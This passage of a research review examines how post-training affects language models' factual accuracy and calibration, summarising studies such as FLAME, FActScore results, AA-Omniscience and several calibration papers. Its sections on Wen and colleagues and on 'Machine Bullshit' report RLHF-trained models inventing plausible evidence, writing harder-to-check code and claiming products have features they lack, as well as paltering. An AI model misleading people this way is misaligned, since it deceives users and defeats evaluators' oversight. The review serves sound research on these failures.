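which rises whenever b is greater than a. Training can therefore add false claims to an answer and still increase the share that are true.

In the biographies, only about 30% of the net increase in claims was true, compared with 44% of the claims already there. The true share of the net increase was 53% for Alpaca Fact and 87% for FAVA. A model presumably runs out of knowledge sooner when writing biographies of obscure people.

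Whether FActScore falls on FAVA depends on the averaging method. Lin and colleagues calculated the share of true claims in each answer and then averaged those shares, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If all the claims are pooled instead, the share of true claims rises from 45% to 51%.

SFT added more false claims to the biographies than DPO did. The pretrained model, given five examples to follow, made 13.5 false claims per biography. SFT raised this to 26.8, and DPO added another 8.2. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant version of the same model, made 43.6. Meta used human preferences, but its demonstrations were also different, so the result cannot be attributed to the preferences alone.

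A smaller experiment on Llama-2 7B helps explain the problem. Lin and colleagues gave the pretrained model a search tool, which raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained a model with DPO, using these more accurate biographies as the preferred answers over ones written without search, and the share fell to 23.5%. When the preferred answers were instead the more accurate of the model's own unaided biographies, the share was 41.6%. The model had apparently learned to imitate the detail of the searched biographies without having the facts to support it, much as Schulman had argued about demonstrations.

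Their remedy, FLAME, handles factual requests separately. For these, SFT uses answers sampled from the pretrained model instead of human ones, so that the model isn't trained to state facts it lacks. DPO then adds pairs chosen by an automatic fact-checker, leaving out any pair whose answers differ too much in helpfulness. Compared with ordinary training, FLAME cut false claims per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and slightly raised the number of true ones. It also improved both figures on the other two sets. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, FLAME's answers beat those of the ordinarily trained model 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not reduce helpfulness.

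FLAME works partly by making a model say less about subjects it hardly knows, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew. This is useful in a biography, but it can't help a model answer a short question about a fact it never learned. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran the method on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model answered 3.2% correctly with FLAME training and 3.4% without it, a difference well within chance.

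### More convincing wrong answers

Even when training leaves accuracy unchanged, it can make mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two tasks whose correct answers they already knew. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model of the same size wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

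Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, first with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and then with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This imitates how the students checked code, but it isn't a human comparison. The table compares each model before and after PPO.

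| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, their judgments after training were less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the mistakes can't explain the increase.

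Both the untrained and trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

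These results change the previous section's calculation about bluffing, which assumed that labellers detect a fixed share of errors. With Chatbot Arena votes as the reward, the share that evaluators detected fell from 53% to 30%. If a hedged answer gets a reward of 0.5, the chance of being right above which a confident answer gets more on average drops from 53% to 16%. New comparisons collected from these evaluators would therefore encourage more bluffing than the old ones did.

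The evaluators were not careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. The reinforcement learning algorithm was not the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the time limit made evaluators depend heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors.

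### Claims that ignore the facts

The models in that study may have had no information showing that their answers were wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model has the relevant fact, or has information that the fact is missing. The title's term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth.

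In their simulated marketplace, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant can see a table of product details, but the customer sees only the prices. The table may state that the cheapest product has the feature, state that it lacks it, or leave the entry blank. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. For Llama-3-8B, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

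| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry is blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and customers who cannot see a product's details are happiest when told it has everything they want. This is an extreme case of labellers who cannot check the answers, so it is weaker evidence about RLHF with careful labellers. But the setup resembles that of an AI product trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

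Liang and colleagues also propose a "Bullshit Index" to measure whether a model's claims follow what it believes. They estimate the belief p by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of its first token. With y = 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, the index is

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose half the statements have a belief of 0.7 and half have 0.3. A model that affirms only the first group has a correlation of 1 and an index of 0. If it also affirms half of the second group, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes has an index of 0 as well, so the sign of the correlation has to be checked separately. In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude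 that the model still registered the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

The weak point is the word "belief". Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who had earlier applied the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT, argue that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues answer that a model's internal representation of reality can serve as an "effective belief". But a token probability is only a rough measure of that representation, and RLHF may change how a model answers multiple-choice questions. The marketplace percentages avoid this problem because they compare claims with information in the prompt.

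The study's other measures are weaker. A language model checked answers for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Human judges barely agreed on these categories (Krippendorff's α of 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The language model matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority is a poor standard when the judges agree so little. The measured increases were also smaller outside the marketplace (about 4 to 10 percentage points) than inside it (27 to 58).

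A measure of accuracy can miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A salesman who says that a fund "has historically shown strong returns" but omits its high risk has said nothing false, so he could score 100% on FActScore. In the marketplace, paltering lowered the value customers got from their decisions, and this harm nearly doubled after RLHF.

### Why the results differ

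Researchers often distinguish closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, from open-book ones, where the prompt contains the facts. (OpenAI's "closed-domain" tasks are open-book in this sense.) The distinction explains only some of the results. TruthfulQA and biography writing are both closed-book, but RLHF helped on TruthfulQA and increased false claims in biographies. The right answer to a question about a common myth is usually in the training data, so the model only has to choose it. The model may have learned few facts about a little-known person, and a reward for detail then leads it to guess.

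A model with the facts in its prompt doesn't need to guess, but it may not report them accurately. The marketplace assistant could read that a feature was missing and still claim that it was there, because nobody who could see the table took part in rewarding the answer. Putting the facts in the prompt protects accuracy only if the labeller can also see them and has time to read them.

Hurried crowdworkers are poor at finding errors, even in ordinary explanations. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) had people and GPT-4 judge whether each of 100 long answers contained any factual error. GPT-4 judged that about half did, so random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. The people and GPT-4 agreed 61% of the time. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77%.

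The right measure of accuracy depends on the length of the answer. On a short question, a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. In a long answer, it can increase the share of claims that are true by leaving out doubtful details, or make more true claims while also adding false ones. Someone who will repeat every sentence, such as a journalist on a deadline, should care most about the number of false claims. The share of true claims matters more to someone who plans to check each claim and wants to know how often the check will confirm it.

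### Hallucination rates in 2026

Public tests of AI models now report wrong answers separately from unanswered questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its accuracy figure is the share of questions answered correctly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question doesn't lower the score.

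In an August 2026 copy of its results, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, both at their highest effort settings, as the leaders on accuracy and on the index. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | about 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 37 | 24% | about 62% |

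When the most accurate models didn't get a question right, they still gave a wrong answer more than 60% of the time, rather than declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but it is so small that it must have achieved this by declining almost every question it didn't know the answer to, so a low rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is.

Accuracy has risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0 on the index. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy, at 57%, and Artificial Analysis reported the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. At the launch, Anthropic's models led the index because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's ranked high because of their accuracy.

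None of this progress can be credited to preference training alone. Larger models can store more facts. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy at the launch might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This training can also affect how often a model makes things up.

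*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models before and after either large-scale training of this kind or fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning from a model trained this way. Hallucination rates rose sharply on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, hallucinated substantially more in long answers.

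If a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, declining to answer never scores higher than guessing. A high hallucination rate in a current model might therefore come from labellers who missed errors or from a grading program that never penalised guessing. A low rate might come from a reward for abstaining that was not based on human preferences.

A developer could separate these causes by running AA-Omniscience on saved copies of one model, taken immediately before and after each stage of training.

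## Does the training make confidence match accuracy?

Post-training usually makes a model overconfident in its token probabilities. When a pretrained model gives an answer 80% probability, it tends to be right about 80% of the time, while the chat model made from it is right less often than its probabilities imply. Researchers have reported this since 2022 but disagree about which training stage causes it. Few have tested whether the chat model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

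### The first observations

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's pretrained models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. This held only when the prompt listed the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token and the model didn't divide its probability among several wordings. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models were biased against choosing it.

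In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. These models looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. If a model puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three, that temperature lowers the 97% to about 68% and raises the others to about 11% each. It is reassuring that one temperature worked for all three tests, because a separate temperature for each could simply have matched the model's average confidence to its average accuracy on that test. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could undo.

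OpenAI published a comparison from before and after post-training in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. The second figure looks small because OpenAI counted the model's confidence in all four options. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is right with probability a. Its confidence in the chosen option is too high by 1 − a, and its confidence in each of the others is too low by (1 − a)/3, so

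$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac14(1-a)+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3}=\frac{1-a}{2}.$$

GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the full MMLU correctly, and a model with that accuracy that was always certain of its answers would have an ECE of about 0.07. If GPT-4's accuracy on this part of the test was similar, the post-trained model was about as badly calibrated as one that was always certain.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 to state a probability along with each answer to questions on trivia, science and common misconceptions. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities of generating those answers, often with about half the ECE. The study compared two measures of confidence in models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that RLHF improves stated confidence, only that stated confidence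 can be the better measure to use after RLHF.

### Six pairs of base and chat models

Chat models differ from pretrained ones in their training and in their prompts, which follow a chat template that marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects by testing six open-weight chat models on MMLU, once with the template and once with the plain prompt used for the pretrained versions.

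| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, chat model with plain prompt | ECE, chat model with template | Brier score, chat model with template | Brier score of always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.246 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
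| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.190 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7, and the template raised them by another 2.7 and 1.1 points. Because accuracy rose too, the models' confidence must have risen by more than ECE did.

The last column is a(1 − a), where a is the chat model's accuracy. A model would get this Brier score by always giving a as its probability of being right. Four of the six chat models scored worse than this, so assuming the model's average accuracy every time would have been better than using its probabilities. All six pretrained models scored better than they would have by always giving their own average accuracy.

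(The paper says that these scores cover all four options, as OpenAI's did. The figures only make sense for the top option, because a model that was certain every time would have an all-option ECE of just 0.21 at the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B.)

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models about their confidence directly. They presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer and measured confidence in three ways. The average ECE over the six models was:

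| Measure of confidence | Pretrained | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Stated confidence did much worse here than the token probability of "true". This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Their models rated answers the models themselves had chosen. In this test, three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so a model that accepts every answer scores very badly. A model can state reasonable confidence in the answers it would normally give and still fail to reject a bad one.

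The models were also more confident in an answer when the template marked it as their own. Moving the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's lowered average confidence by 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. GPT-5.2's confidence also fell, by 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy should have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest using the effect to improve calibration, by presenting the model's answer as the user's and then asking how likely it is to be correct. This lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 without retraining.

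Much of that gain may come from lower confidence alone. When the models gave percentages, their confidence in the four options added up to about 315% in the assistant's turn and 243% in the user's, instead of 100%. That averages 79% and 61% per option. If a model gave every option the same confidence, lowering that confidence from 79% to 61% would improve its Brier score by 0.16 without making it any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measured improvement was 0.195.

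### Why pretrained models are calibrated

Most factual questions have no lettered options, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, usually with the help of another language model. If 28 of the 50 answers date the collapse of the Tay Bridge to 1879, the model's confidence in that date is 56%. Across more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many chat models were not well calibrated, and were typically overconfident.

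Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. Treating the rest as a single alternative, its average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3=0.696,$$

and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. If the model can easily learn such a correction, pretraining should already have found it. Preference training lacks this pressure, because a higher score can pay for raising an answer's probability well above its chance of being right.

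The correction is only easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution from the question alone. Where the predictions were good, the model was also well calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the model can't predict where its reasoning will lead. Pretrained models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only slightly more common than the next. A chat model that reasons before answering may therefore be miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

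To separate the training stages, the study compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the DPO data came from GPT-4's ratings of answers, so the comparison tests preference training but not the effect of using human preferences.

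### Preference collapse and its repair

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, the tendency of preference training to turn a modest majority for one answer into near certainty. They argue that the effect extends to questions outside the preference data, so that a model given options A to D puts nearly all its probability on one, whether or not it is correct.

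The theory is plausible, but the experiments mainly document overconfidence and don't show that collapsed preferences cause it. One of the four models, Vicuna-7B, points to another cause. Xiao and colleagues label it an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online. Vicuna therefore had SFT but no preference training of its own, and its ECE was still 0.142. It may have copied a confident manner from the chatbot in those conversations.

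Their remedy is to train the finished model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the letter of the right answer. They compared this with choosing the best single temperature for each model. The table gives ECE on new questions from the three sources used in training, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions from a different source.

| Model | Same sources: original | One temperature | Further training | ARC: original | One temperature | Further training |
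|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B (SFT) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Further training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% and raised accuracy on the same questions by 1.4 to 4.0 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, the extra right answers account for between a tenth and two fifths of the improvement in ECE, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. GPT-4 rated the further-trained models' ordinary answers better than the original models' in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so a model apparently doesn't have to be overconfident to be helpful.

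The advantage of further training over temperature scaling depends on the measure. Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise expected calibration error (ECE), which checks the probability of every option instead of only the top one. By this measure, temperature scaling did better for all four models on the original question sources, but further training did better for three of the four on ARC.

They also propose a theory of when a model's calibration can be repaired. They define a critical accuracy as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Below it, they say, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and above it, perfect calibration is impossible. Both claims follow from the definition, and they leave open how to find the critical accuracy for a real network. Their experiments show that pursuing calibration alone can ruin accuracy. When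 they trained the Llama model only to minimise calibration error, its ECE fell to 0.0002 and its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as random guessing.

### A reward for agreeing with false claims

If labellers reward agreement with users, the resulting model's confidence might stop matching its accuracy. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to produce this effect in Qwen3-8B. Prompts contained a wrong answer, and a scripted reward gave +1 for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. A control model was trained with SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

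Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. A difference of 0.006 or more would arise by chance 38% of the time. The training may have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, which Sahoo attributes to its instruction tuning. That suggests the starting model, which the paper calls pretrained, had already been through post-training and could have lost some calibration then. The experiment used no human comparisons or learned reward model, so it provides little evidence about whether ordinary RLHF harms calibration.

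### Which stage does the harm

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, blame instruction tuning itself for overconfidence. They first compared released models before and after instruction tuning and found clear overconfidence afterwards. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because models labelled "instruction-tuned" have often had preference training as well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also use the term in this broad sense when they call instruction tuning the main source of miscalibration.

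The better evidence comes from models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves on a dataset of demonstrations, with no preference stage. Calibration on MMLU still suffered. Label smoothing reduced the damage with a negligible effect on accuracy. Ordinary SFT treats the next token in a demonstration as 100% certain. Label smoothing lowers this to

$$1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{K}$$

and gives each of the other tokens λ/K, where K is the size of the vocabulary and λ is small. With λ = 0.1, the ideal confidence in a fully predictable token is just over 90%. The method helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but did much less for versions with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters.

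Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had reached a similar view of SFT. They followed LLaMA-7B through instruction tuning and RLHF, testing its confidence in the next word of ordinary text, in names in Wikipedia passages and in answers to MMLU. Instruction tuning harmed calibration, and did more harm when another language model had written the demonstrations. Updating only a small part of the network limited the harm. They reported that RLHF helped maintain calibration.

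Two studies attribute the loss of calibration to SFT, while in the Mistral comparison SFT was far less harmful than DPO. These results are fairly easy to reconcile, because Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data. Most demonstrations are conversations, so a test with single-letter answers is quite unlike them. The Mistral models instead answered trivia and mathematics questions in full sentences after seeing five examples.

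The theory also assumes that training stops before the loss on new text starts to rise, and developers don't always stop there. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs because labellers preferred the results, even though the loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after the first epoch. The extra epochs make a model more certain of the demonstrations it has seen but worse at predicting new ones. A light SFT stage could therefore leave calibration nearly intact while a heavy one ruins it, even though both use the same loss function.

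Preference training then adds a separate pressure towards certainty, whose size depends on β and on the reward. That could explain why RLHF did little harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and a great deal in Kadavath and colleagues'. The studies differ so much in what they changed and measured that their figures can't be ranked against each other:

| Study | What the comparison tests | Measure of confidence |
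|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on human comparisons | Probabilities of option letters |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | All post-training together | Probabilities of option letters |
| Zhu and colleagues | Instruction tuning, then RLHF | Probabilities of next tokens and option letters |
| Nakkiran and colleagues, for Mistral | SFT, then DPO on GPT-4's ratings | Agreement among sampled answers |
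| Xiao and colleagues | Repair of three DPO models and one SFT model | Probabilities of option letters |
| Huang and colleagues | SFT, with and without label smoothing | Probabilities of option letters |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | All post-training together, and the chat template | Option letters, "true" and stated confidence |
| Sahoo | A scripted reward for agreement | Probabilities of option letters |

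Kadavath and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a reward model trained on human comparisons, but their experiment was brief and used models from 2022. It shows that such training can damage token confidence. How much damage it does in a current model, beyond what SFT has already done, remains unknown.

### Lost information or a distorted scale

A developer can correct confidence that is uniformly too high. If training has erased the difference in confidence between reliable and doubtful answers, that difference is much harder to recover. Adjusting the temperature helps to tell these cases apart because it rescales the probabilities without adding information about which answers are right.

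Kadavath and colleagues' result suggests that training had mainly distorted the scale of their models' confidence. After the adjustment, the observed frequencies roughly followed the predicted ones over a range of probabilities, which couldn't happen if the predictions were uninformative. In Xiao and colleagues' models, the best temperature removed 42% to 60% of the ECE on the original question sources. On ARC, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for Olmo 2. Some of the distortion therefore varied between questions or between subjects, as one would expect if the reward favours features unrelated to the model's original confidence. Further training succeeded, but that doesn't prove the missing information was still in the network, because the 3,000 new questions came with correct answers, which supplied information themselves.

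Comparing AUROC before and after preference training would answer the question more directly, but none of these studies reports that comparison for token confidence. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) gives a partial answer. Chat models' probabilities evidently still carry useful information, but without the pretrained versions for comparison, one can't tell how much was lost.

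People's access to the model determines whether they can use the confidence information that survives training. Suppose a pretrained model gives its most likely answer a probability of 90% on one question and 99% on another, and training multiplies all log-odds by 2.5. The odds rise from 9 to 243 on the first question and from 99 to about 97,500 on the second. A developer who can read these probabilities can apply a temperature of 2.5 and recover the original 90% and 99% exactly. A user who can only ask the question repeatedly can't do this. Before training, 50 attempts would give the most likely answer about 45 times on the first question and 49 or 50 times on the second. After training, all 50 attempts have an 81% chance of agreeing even on the first question, so the model usually looks equally certain on both.

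Leng and colleagues ran the one direct test for stated confidence. PPO barely changed the AUROC of Llama-3's stated confidence and slightly lowered Mistral's, but both models had started at only 0.56 after SFT, so there was little information to lose. Kadavath and colleagues had reached 0.86 on trivia questions by training a pretrained model to predict whether it would answer correctly. Their model was much larger and the questions were different, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, the low AUROC may mean that little of a network's information reaches its stated confidence. Rescaling the stated numbers with a temperature can't recover the rest.

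## Rewarding truth and calibrated confidence directly

Labellers' preferences reward a true answer only when labellers can tell that it is true. A developer can instead base the reward on a fact check, or on how well the model's stated confidence matches the result. Some methods keep pairwise comparisons and change only how they choose the winner. Others drop preferences and reward correct answers and accurate probabilities.

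### Comparisons ranked by a fact-checker

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues kept DPO but used a program to pick the winner of each pair. They sampled several answers to a prompt, such as a request for a biography, and split each answer into single claims. The answer whose claims were more reliable won. One version checked the claims against Wikipedia, as FActScore does. The other, which needed no reference text, turned each claim into a question, put the question to a language model many times, and scored the claim by how often the model gave the same answer.

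They report that the method cut the rate of factual errors by 58% in biographies and 40% in answers to medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat of the same size (7 billion parameters). Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat for general helpfulness on other data, so the comparison reflects the whole training procedure, not just the change of judge.

A model can raise its share of true claims by saying less. For example, a biography might contain 20 claims, 14 of them true. If the model drops the ten claims it is least sure of, and nine of the remaining ten are true, the share rises from 70% to 90%, but the reader loses five true claims along with five false ones. FLAME guards against this by limiting how far the two answers in a pair may differ in helpfulness.

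Another weakness of the version without reference text is that it rewards mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model dates the collapse of the Tay Bridge to 1878 in 45 of 50 attempts, the wrong year scores 90% and training makes it more common.

### Low scores for unfamiliar claims

A learned reward model also lacks information about some topics. When it scores a biography of an obscure actress, it cannot reliably tell whether the details are true, and reinforcement learning will favour the invented details that it scores too highly.

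Kang and colleagues found that a model's guesses resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. They then applied this finding to reward models. If the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data have low scores, the reward model tends to give low scores to other unfamiliar text. Reinforcement learning with such a conservative reward model produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than with an ordinary one.

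This is a form of pessimism that doesn't depend on several reward models disagreeing. The drawback is that obscure truths are hard to distinguish from inventions. If a policy is right about obscure details 80% of the time and the reward model scores them all as probably false, training removes four true details for every false one. The policy can then score well with safe, familiar statements.

### Rewarding a reader's forecast

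Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a language model for writing paragraphs that help a reader make good predictions. These paragraphs can include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader, which is another language model, uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The writing model receives a higher reward when the reader gives the true answer a high probability.

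If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, it is a proper scoring rule. In the Tay Bridge example, the writer gives 1879 a probability of 55%, 1878 a probability of 30% and all other years together 15%. A paragraph that passes on these figures earns, on average,

$$0.55\log 0.55+0.30\log 0.30+0.15\log 0.15=-0.97.$$

A paragraph that convinces the reader that 1879 is 98% likely, leaving 1% for each alternative, scores −2.08 on average. A vague paragraph also scores poorly, because a reader who learns nothing from it has to spread the probability over many years.

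Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way, after SFT that taught it to state its confidence. In tests with simulated and human readers, it was much better calibrated than models trained for factuality alone, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which were not part of the training.

The writer could still learn habits that suit the simulated reader but mislead people, for example if the simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 90% and most people take it to mean 70%. Claims that no question covers also go unchecked.

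### Factual rewards for long answers

A policy has more chances to exploit a fact-checker during reinforcement learning than when it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, because the checker keeps scoring new answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found that using a score like FActScore directly as the reward led to less detailed and less relevant answers. It instead used a reward that combined the share of true claims, the amount of detail and relevance to the question.

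A simplified reward shows why all three matter. The reward is the fraction of an answer's claims that are true plus 0.1 × log(1 + F), where F is the number of true claims.

| Answer | True claims | Share true | Share plus detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe claims | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| A full answer | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| The full answer with ten irrelevant truths added | 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 1.23 |

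If the reward measures only the share of claims that are correct, the shortest answer scores highest. Adding a reward for detail raises the full answer above the shortest one, but a padded answer then scores highest, so the reward also has to measure whether the answer addresses the question. The model trained with all three parts had a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower on average across six benchmarks, and its answers were 23% more detailed and no less helpful overall.

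*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the policy's answers with the pretrained model's knowledge instead of looking facts up during training. The policy is rewarded for including facts from a checklist that falls within that knowledge, so saying less lowers its reward. A self-assessment component, also based on the pretrained model's knowledge, discourages doubtful claims. The method improved factuality on several benchmarks for long answers and takes little compute, but it cannot correct errors already in the pretrained model's knowledge. If that model confidently gave 1878 as the year the bridge fell, a policy that repeated the wrong date would still count as consistent.

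### A penalty for wrong answers

Short questions allow a simpler reward, because each answer is right, wrong or missing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, analyse a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

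$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

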